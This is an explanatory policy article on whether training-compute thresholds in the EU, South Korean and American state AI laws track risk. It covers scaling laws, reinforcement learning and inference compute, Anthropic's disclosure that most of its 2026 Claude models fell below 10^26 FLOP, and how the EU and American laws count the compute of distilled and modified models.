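# Compute thresholds in AI regulation when risk does not rise steadily with scale

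## Compute thresholds and the laws that use them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence model, above which legal duties begin. The European Union, South Korea and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have each enacted a law that contains one. Legislators use the threshold to pick out a few very large general-purpose models and leave the many smaller ones mostly alone. They are concerned about risk, but a model's risk is hard to measure, so they use training compute as a proxy because it is easy to measure.

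Computation is a useful proxy for danger if danger rises with it. If some mid-size models are more dangerous than the largest ones, or if cheap models do more damage because far more people use them, a rule for the largest models covers the wrong ones. California's governor raised this concern in 2024, and the state legislature included a version of it in the law it passed a year later.

### What training compute measures

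A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed during training. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point.

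A standard estimate needs only two facts about a model:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the computer performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four, which brings the total to about six.

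For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a little under two thirds of 10^25, the higher of two European thresholds, and about a sixteenth of 10^26, the threshold in the American and Korean laws. The same model would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 and 240 trillion to reach 10^26. In practice, a developer aiming for 10^26 also makes the model larger. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP.

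The formula is rough. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those models N should count only the active parameters. The formula also leaves out later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training program rewards good results. The American statutes explicitly include those stages, and their rules for models built from other models are even more complicated.

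A FLOP count is a total number of floating-point operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, and Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* both mistakenly describe the unit as operations per second. Taken literally, that would mean the laws regulate computers based on their speed.

Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining frontier model* that legislators favor compute because it is easy to count and hard to fake. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before there is a model to test, because they have to budget for chips and electricity. California's statute requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definition every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can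 verify it.

### The current laws

The table gives the position in early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws are on the books but have not yet taken effect.

| Law | Status | Threshold (FLOP) | Added conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, guideline for general-purpose models | In force | 10^23 | Model generates text, images or video | Technical documentation; copyright policy |
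| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | More than 10^25 | Provider can rebut the presumption of systemic risk; Commission can designate models below the line | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and reduce risks; report incidents; maintain cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | All: transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework, summarize assessments of catastrophic risk |
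| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Same revenue test; exemption for academic research at accredited New York colleges | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | More than 10^26 | Same revenue test | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also pay for a yearly independent audit |
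| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026; no fines for the first year | 10^26 or more | Model must also be state of the art and able to affect life, safety or fundamental rights widely and significantly | Risk management over the model's whole life; incident response, with a first report within 24 hours |

Compute thresholds have different legal roles in different jurisdictions. In the EU, a threshold serves as evidence of a model's capabilities. A general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model far below the threshold, using criteria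 that include more than compute. The 10^23 figure has less legal weight because it comes from guidelines, which the Commission issued in July 2025 to explain which models count as general-purpose.

American state laws use a compute threshold to define the models they cover. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the statute, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is therefore outside the law however capable it is, and officials can neither add it nor exempt a weak model above the threshold.

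South Korea's rules for high-performance AI apply only to models that meet a compute threshold and the other two conditions in the table. The science ministry set the threshold at 10^26 in the decree implementing the Act, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes. These rules can therefore exempt a large model that turns out to be harmless, but they cannot cover a small one that turns out to be dangerous. Only the EU can correct both kinds of mistake, so a failure of compute as a proxy for risk would do the most damage to the American laws.

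Those laws also use revenue to decide which duties apply to a developer. SB 53 has two tiers, and a smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, although CSIS describes the law as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue. It is unclear how much the lower tier matters in practice. The penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* names only large frontier developers, who face up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

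Enforcement is new nearly everywhere. The European Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers only on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Illinois went furthest in the United States. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the outside auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three state laws are so similar that they now amount to a national standard in practice. If so, 10^26 is in practice the US compute threshold, regardless of what Congress does.

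### Where the numbers came from

The American threshold of 10^26 operations is older than any of these statutes. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government when they trained a model with more than that many operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS finds that the figure remains the reference point for most state bills. It also finds that the EU's negotiators used the figure as a benchmark while they drafted their own chapter.

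The order also set a second, lower threshold, no longer in force, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Reporting for these models was required from 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. The drafters evidently thought that a specialized model could be a concern at a size that would be trivial for a chatbot. None of the laws in the table has a separate threshold for biology, and a model built only to handle proteins might well fall outside the American definitions at any size, because it is not designed for general output.

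Both main thresholds reflect the technology of 2023. According to Rijo, GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first publicly disclosed model at or above 10^25, so the European threshold was roughly at the frontier of the time and the American one was about ten times higher. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The Act gives the Commission the power to do so. Legislators amended other parts of the Act during 2026, but in October Rijo still gave the threshold as 10^25. California's first review is due by 1 January 2027 and can only recommend a change to the legislature.

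The number of models above these thresholds is hard to establish. The research group Epoch AI keeps the most widely used estimates. Rijo cites its count of 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025. CSIS, also drawing on Epoch, gives about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 as of May 2026 and three above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. A trained model cannot lose compute, so the apparent fall from 33 to about 18 must come from different selections of models or revised estimates. None of the three largest is from 2026, most likely because developers, who can easily count their own compute, have stopped publishing the parameter and token counts that outsiders need to estimate it.

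### What California's lawmakers conceded

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first American attempt to attach binding safety duties to a compute threshold. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of compute to train, with a second tier for expensive fine-tuned versions. Its requirements were heavy by later standards, as developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, and operators of computing clusters would have had duties too.

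Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this approach "could give the public a false sense of security" and that small, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered.

A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test. His objection also applies to that law. The main change was that SB 53 requires disclosure, where SB 1047 would have required shutdown controls, and a badly aimed rule does less harm when its requirements are lighter. In its findings, the legislature says it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but concedes that models from smaller companies, or models "that are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk", in which case "additional legislation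 may be needed at that time".

Earlier versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act included provisions to address this, but neither provision reached the final text. SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if less well-resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, came to pose substantial catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act had a tier for distilled models (small models trained on the outputs of a stronger one) once their compute cost reached $5 million. CSIS links that tier to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025.

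All of this shows that lawmakers took the worry seriously, but it is not evidence that the worry is correct. Newsom's message and the legislature's finding are both hedged with "may", and neither includes data.

### Monotonic risk and three ways it could fail

Risk is monotonic in compute if using more training compute never makes a model less risky. Formally, R(A) ≤ R(B) whenever A < B, where R(C) is the risk from a model with training compute C. If this condition holds, every model above a compute threshold is at least as risky as every model below it. The threshold may still be too high or too low, but it never exempts a model while covering a less risky one.

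The finding in SB 53 is compatible with risk that always rises with scale. As training methods improve, a model of 10^25 FLOP may in a few years be able to do what once took 10^26. It may then be dangerous, even if the largest models of its time are more dangerous still. In that case the threshold would be too high, and lowering it, as several proposals would, could be enough. Newsom's veto message makes the stronger claim that a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one that exists at the same time. If so, risk does not always rise with scale, and lowering the threshold to cover the smaller model would still leave every larger, less dangerous model under the same duties.

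People who say that compute thresholds miss dangerous small models may have any of these claims in mind:

1. Compute predicts capability poorly. Capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted and equipped, and two models with equal training compute may differ widely in it.
2. Hazard peaks below the frontier. Hazard is the expected harm from one use, and for some kinds of harm it may be highest in mid-size or distilled models.
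3. Total harm peaks below the frontier. Total harm is hazard added up over all uses, and cheap models may have so many more users that they do more damage overall.

Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Capability might vary widely among models trained with similar compute but still rise with compute on average. A threshold would then miss some capable models and catch some weaker ones, but the largest models would still, on average, warrant the most scrutiny. Even if compute predicted capability perfectly, hazard might peak at mid-size models, for instance because they are capable enough to attempt a task but not to do it safely.

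The claim about total harm needs no peak in hazard at all. Write h(C) for the hazard of a model with compute C and n(C) for the number of times people use it, so that total harm is

H(C) = h(C) × n(C)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a frontier model causes 5 units of harm per million uses and a small model causes 1. If people use the frontier model 10 million times and the small model 200 million times, the frontier model causes 50 units of harm and the small model causes 200. The small model causes four times as much harm in total, even though it causes one-fifth as much per use. Whether real models follow this pattern depends on how fast use grows as price falls.

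It also depends on which harms the law is meant to prevent. The American statutes define catastrophic risk by a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Ten million small frauds would not meet that definition, because each is a separate incident. Heavy use still matters under this definition, because each additional use is another chance of a catastrophe. The EU's code of practice for large models also covers risks such as large-scale manipulation, where the harm is almost entirely the sum of small effects on many people.

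## How well training compute predicts what a model can do

Training compute predicts capability well enough for regulators to use it to decide which models to examine first. Heim and Koessler, its leading academic defenders, claim little more for it. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), they describe how more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The first two, which determine how well compute predicts capability, have become looser since the paper was published.

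### The case for a first filter

Much of the case for compute is practical. Developers can count it easily and estimate it before training starts, whereas testing for dangerous abilities requires at least a partly trained model. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or methods. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. A test is easier to game, since a developer can train a model to do badly on it without losing anything else. Finally, compute is expensive enough that a high threshold does not affect startups and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26.

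*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, gives nearly the same list of advantages and calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece published soon after the veto of SB 1047, argues that regulators who judged models purely by their abilities, without a compute threshold, would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that nobody has reason to fear.

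All three attach the same condition, that compute should determine which models are examined closely, with safeguards then based on the findings. Heim and Koessler argue that duties triggered by a cruder proxy should be cheaper and more provisional. Notifying a regulator costs the developer of a harmless model very little, while a duty to restrict the model could cost a lot. They accept some precautions from the start, such as protecting the trained model against theft, if the developer can drop them once tests show that the model is safe.

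The condition has the same gap as South Korea's rules, because a dangerous model below the threshold never undergoes the later tests. Those tests can clear a harmless model above the threshold, so missing a dangerous model is the more serious error for a first filter.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote the first full critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in 2024. She questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had neglected the purpose of thresholds and inaccurately described the laws that contain them. They agree that the proxy is crude, but they expected it to weaken slowly, with any shift spread over "an extended period". OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, within months of their paper, and Hooker's warning has proved more accurate about the speed of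 change.

### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. To measure how well it does this, researchers give it text it has not seen and average the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. This average is called the loss. A model that correctly predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

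Loss falls as a power of training compute. This relationship is called a scaling law, and a common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and researchers fit A and α to measurements. The improvement is smooth but slow. If α is 0.05, for illustration, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the reducible loss. Halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

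A scaling law describes one kind of model, trained in one way on one mix of data, but developers use different models, training methods and data. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared about 100 publicly available models and found large differences between model families in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. A single law fitted all the models only when each family had its own efficiency. A legal threshold applies the same compute figure to every family despite these differences.

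Even within a model family, the loss does not determine any particular ability. It is an average over all kinds of text, so whether a model learns to multiply hardly affects it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Some researchers think that such jumps come from the way tests are scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so steady progress on digits looks like a sudden ability to do arithmetic. This explanation is good but doesn't help a regulator much, because many dangerous tasks also consist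 of steps that must all succeed, and the risk depends on whether the whole attempt works.

Larger models can even do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Heim and Koessler cite examples, although in some of them performance improved again as models grew further.

### Better algorithms and data

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same loss with less compute, through better model designs, better training methods and better data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites older estimates that these improvements were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that once took C₀ operations takes, t years later,

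C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If training efficiency triples each year, a capability level that took 10^26 FLOP to reach in 2024 takes 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in 2026. If efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it takes about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At either rate, a developer in 2026 can stay under the 10^26 threshold with a model well beyond the capability level that the threshold would have caught in 2024.

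Progress of this kind changes the ranking of models from different years, though it need not change the ranking of models trained at the same time if every developer benefits equally. If efficiency triples each year, a 2026 model trained on 5 × 10^25 FLOP matches a 2024 model trained on 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The law would exempt the 2026 model but still cover a much weaker 2024 model trained on 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

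Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep pace with algorithmic progress. Heim and Koessler point out that this would cover more and more small developers, which would remove one of the main advantages of using compute. They also argue that the threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve, because society may get better at coping with a given capability. Regulators could instead base the threshold on "effective compute", the amount a model would have needed with the methods of some earlier date. Heim and Koessler advise against this for now, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it and outsiders would struggle to check a developer's figure.

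Recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, a developer that multiplies its compute by the same factor every year should see the loss fall more and more slowly. So either OpenAI's compute began to grow much faster or its methods improved sharply, and the loss figures alone don't show which. The sample of code was also small, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes.

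### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind. Reinforcement learning has since become a major source of capability. Developers use it to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The article compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the score rose from 48% to 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining, and that spending the same amount on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. Part of the gain comes from letting o1 think for longer, so the comparison overstates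 what training alone achieved. Similarly, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

Heim and Koessler knew that the stages after pretraining could be powerful, and they cite estimates that the improvements available by 2023 were worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. They still recommended counting pretraining alone, partly because the later stages used so little compute. American and European lawmakers chose to count the later stages too, but the total can still understate what a model can do, because a small amount of reinforcement learning can improve a model as much as a great deal of pretraining. For example, a model pretrained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and given a tenth more for reinforcement learning has a legal total of 5.5 × 10^25, a little over half the American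 threshold. If the added stage is worth a factor of 20, the model performs like one pretrained with 10^27.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced) gives the figures behind his argument in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

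| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, which came out within a few months of it.

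GPT-4.5 is one of the three models that CSIS lists above 10^26 FLOP, and o3 is not on the list. If the list is right, the American threshold would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the stronger model. Lowering the threshold could bring o3 in, but o3 would still rank below GPT-4.5 on compute. These estimates are uncertain, however. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that training GPT-4o itself took nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put o3 above the threshold as well.

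Mowshowitz reads the loss data as showing little difference in pretraining between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If that is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and from training done after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Much of what reinforcement learning can achieve still depends on pretraining. Epoch AI stresses that reasoning training needs a strong base model, and the two have improved together in Anthropic's recent releases. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, while the capability score rose from 169.9 to 179.4. Ranking models by compute is least accurate when one developer has used far more reinforcement learning than another, as happened when reasoning models were new. The gap may narrow as everyone adopts the technique, but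 nobody has yet measured whether it has. Epoch AI is less hopeful because the number of factors that determine capability keeps growing. It argues that legislators could simply update the compute threshold if only pretraining methods had changed.

### Computation spent on the answer

Running a trained model, which is called inference, also takes compute, but this does not count as training compute. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10^13 FLOP for a 200-token answer. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 100 times as much compute, and on a hard problem the answer is often much better.

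Users can also ask a model the same question many times and keep the best result. Developers can therefore shift some of their spending from training to inference and get an equally capable system with less training compute, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds* explains. Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI found that o3 did significantly better with tools than without them. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo warned that governments were writing laws around larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference time.

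Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of capability began to rise faster at about the time reasoning models appeared. Heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. One of the four measures it examined, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tight conditions. How large an advance a model appears to be may therefore depend on the tools and attempts a test allows.

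This is awkward for any rule that classifies a model once, at the end of training. The developer knows the training compute by then, but each customer decides later how much inference to buy. Transformer suggested also counting compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, though it called the last idea "a bit of a fudge". Counting inference compute would also require a standard budget, since the amount a model uses to answer varies.

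### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese press report, he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He said that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation.

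Until then, the argument that frontier models could fall below the American threshold had relied largely on outsiders' estimates. The figure includes the stages after pretraining, according to a follow-up statement described by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong. The American laws count those stages too, so a Claude model below 10^26 is not a "frontier model" under any of the three state laws, even if it was among the most capable in the world when it was released.

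McCandlish did not say which models he meant or give any numbers. In the same discussion Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public clues, points out that he said only "most", so Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above the threshold. If they are, the American laws still cover the top of Anthropic's range but miss the tier just below it. The statement also covers only released models, and Anthropic uses stronger ones internally. It doesn't reveal much about other companies either. McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see their figures and believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so a rival might need well over 10^26 FLOP for the same result.

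In an earlier passage quoted by Simon Willison, the business scholar Ethan Mollick reported that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was not a 10^26 model, but that future models would be much bigger. Most of the following year's models still stayed below 10^26.

Outsiders could not have worked this out reliably. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and after the disclosure he considered figures about four times lower. *Model size scaling* had put Mythos 5 at roughly 1.3 × 10^27. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Heim and Koessler claim that outsiders can verify compute, but doing so requires access to the records of whoever ran the chips, and public estimates are a poor substitute.

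Anthropic now wants lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, but Kaplan's argument poses a problem for any limit on a single training run. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total compute may therefore predict the capability of its next model better than the compute used in that model's training run.

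## How the compute of distilled and modified models is counted

Developers train many small models on the outputs of larger ones, or build them from existing models. The computation behind such a model is spread over several training runs, sometimes at different companies, so a law with a compute threshold needs a rule for which runs count. The choice of rule can change a model's counted compute more than a hundredfold, and the European and American rules differ.

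### How distillation works

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer trains or gets access to a teacher, runs it on a large amount of text, records its outputs, and trains the student to reproduce them.

A developer that controls the teacher can record the probability it gave to every possible next token. Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the mat". From the text alone, a model learns only that the last word was "mat". From the teacher, the student might learn that "mat" had a probability of 40%, "floor" 20% and "sofa" 10%, which is far more information. In ordinary pretraining the loss on a token x is −log q(x), where q is the probability that the model assigned. In distillation it is

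−Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Customers who pay for access to a model usually see only the text it writes, but they can have it answer millions of questions and train a student model on the answers. Epoch AI classes this method separately, as synthetic data, while New York's lawmakers counted both methods as distillation.

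Distillation can save a lot of training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate a saving of up to tenfold, mainly because students are often about a tenth of their teacher's size. But a student that small may not be as good as its teacher. They also cite a comparison at equal performance, in which the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than undistilled ones, a 2.5-fold saving. None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher.

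### Three amounts of compute

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher model, produce its outputs, and train the student model on them. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters trains on 40 trillion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters then trains on the teacher's outputs over 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and producing outputs takes about two.

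| Source of compute | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's training | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Teacher's outputs | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Student's training | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Total | | 1.09 × 10^26 |

The student's training alone takes less than a tenth of the European threshold of 10^25 operations and less than a hundredth of the American threshold of 10^26. The total exceeds both thresholds if it also includes training the teacher and producing the teacher's outputs. Producing the outputs takes about 17 times as much compute as training the student on them, because the teacher is 50 times larger.

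Neither count measures what the student can do. The low count leaves out the training of the teacher, which gave the student most of its abilities, while the high count hardly depends on the student. A student with only 1 billion parameters would be much weaker but would have almost the same high count, 1.08 × 10^26 operations. Meta distilled its small and mid-size Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, and a full count would add all of Behemoth's compute to each of them.

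### What the EU counts

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must count the compute used to generate any training data that is not publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the teacher model that generated it. Discarded data is included, so a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The student model in the example therefore has a total of 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold.

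The total is not far over the threshold, and using 11 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would bring it back under, to 9.3 × 10^24. The Commission also accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%, so a provider could in good faith report 9.8 × 10^24 for the original example. Publishing the outputs would reduce the student's count much more, to 7.2 × 10^23. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data.

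The European count depends on the teacher's size and the amount of output, but not on how good the teacher is. A teacher of the same size trained on ten times as much text would probably produce a better student, but the student's count would not change.

The teacher in the example is well over the European threshold, but the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. Harned pointed out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm briefing from the time of SB 1047, that a company could keep the teacher off that market and sell only the student. The Commission's later guidelines may limit this, because they treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it sells. Using the teacher to train a student for sale might qualify, though the Commission doesn't include distillation among its examples.

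### What the American laws count

California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". A student model trained from scratch contains none of its teacher's parameters, so it is hard to describe it as a modified version of the teacher. On that reading, the student in the example counts as 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the law's compute threshold.

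In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) treats it as an open question whether a distilled model's compute should include the compute used to train its teacher. He suggests that the California Department of Technology may need to include it, because a developer could otherwise train a large teacher and release only a student with similar abilities. The department can only recommend changes. New York's regulator can write rules, as Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, so it might be able to settle the matter sooner.

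A company that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer under these laws, even if it never releases the teacher. If its revenue is high enough, its safety framework must cover risks from internal use. But it has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a frontier model, so if the student doesn't count as one, the company can release it without a report.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered frontier models and any model distilled from one at a compute cost of more than $5 million. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

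The clause would not have covered the student in the example, because its teacher, at just below 10^26 FLOP, was not a frontier model under the bill. The student's own training would also cost only about $500,000, at Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, or almost $9 million with the teacher's outputs included. The bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, including distilled ones. A newcomer with one cheap student would therefore have been exempt, although CSIS traces the clause to such a model, DeepSeek-R1.

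The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced this text with California's approach. The New York State Senate's version of the new definition still counts later modifications toward the 10^26 threshold but no longer includes the distillation clause. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, has nearly the same counting rule, and its definition also has no distillation clause.

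### Modifying someone else's model

The American counting rule is also unclear when one company fine-tunes another's model. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which heavily uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service and had to count Alibaba's original compute, it might become a large frontier developer and have to write and publish a safety framework. If the original compute did not count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could offer near-frontier models built on open weights with little oversight. Curl would count all the compute but limit the duties to companies with a substantial AI development business.

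The definition of a frontier developer may already exclude Airbnb. New York's text defines one as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. If only the person's own computing power counts, a company that adds a little fine-tuning to a very large model is not a frontier developer. This reading would also exclude Cursor, so it would remove the unwanted burden on companies like Airbnb but leave the gap in coverage.

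The European Commission instead uses a proportion of the original model's training compute. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the original had systemic risk, however, the company takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new version. The Commission chose a proportion because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third.

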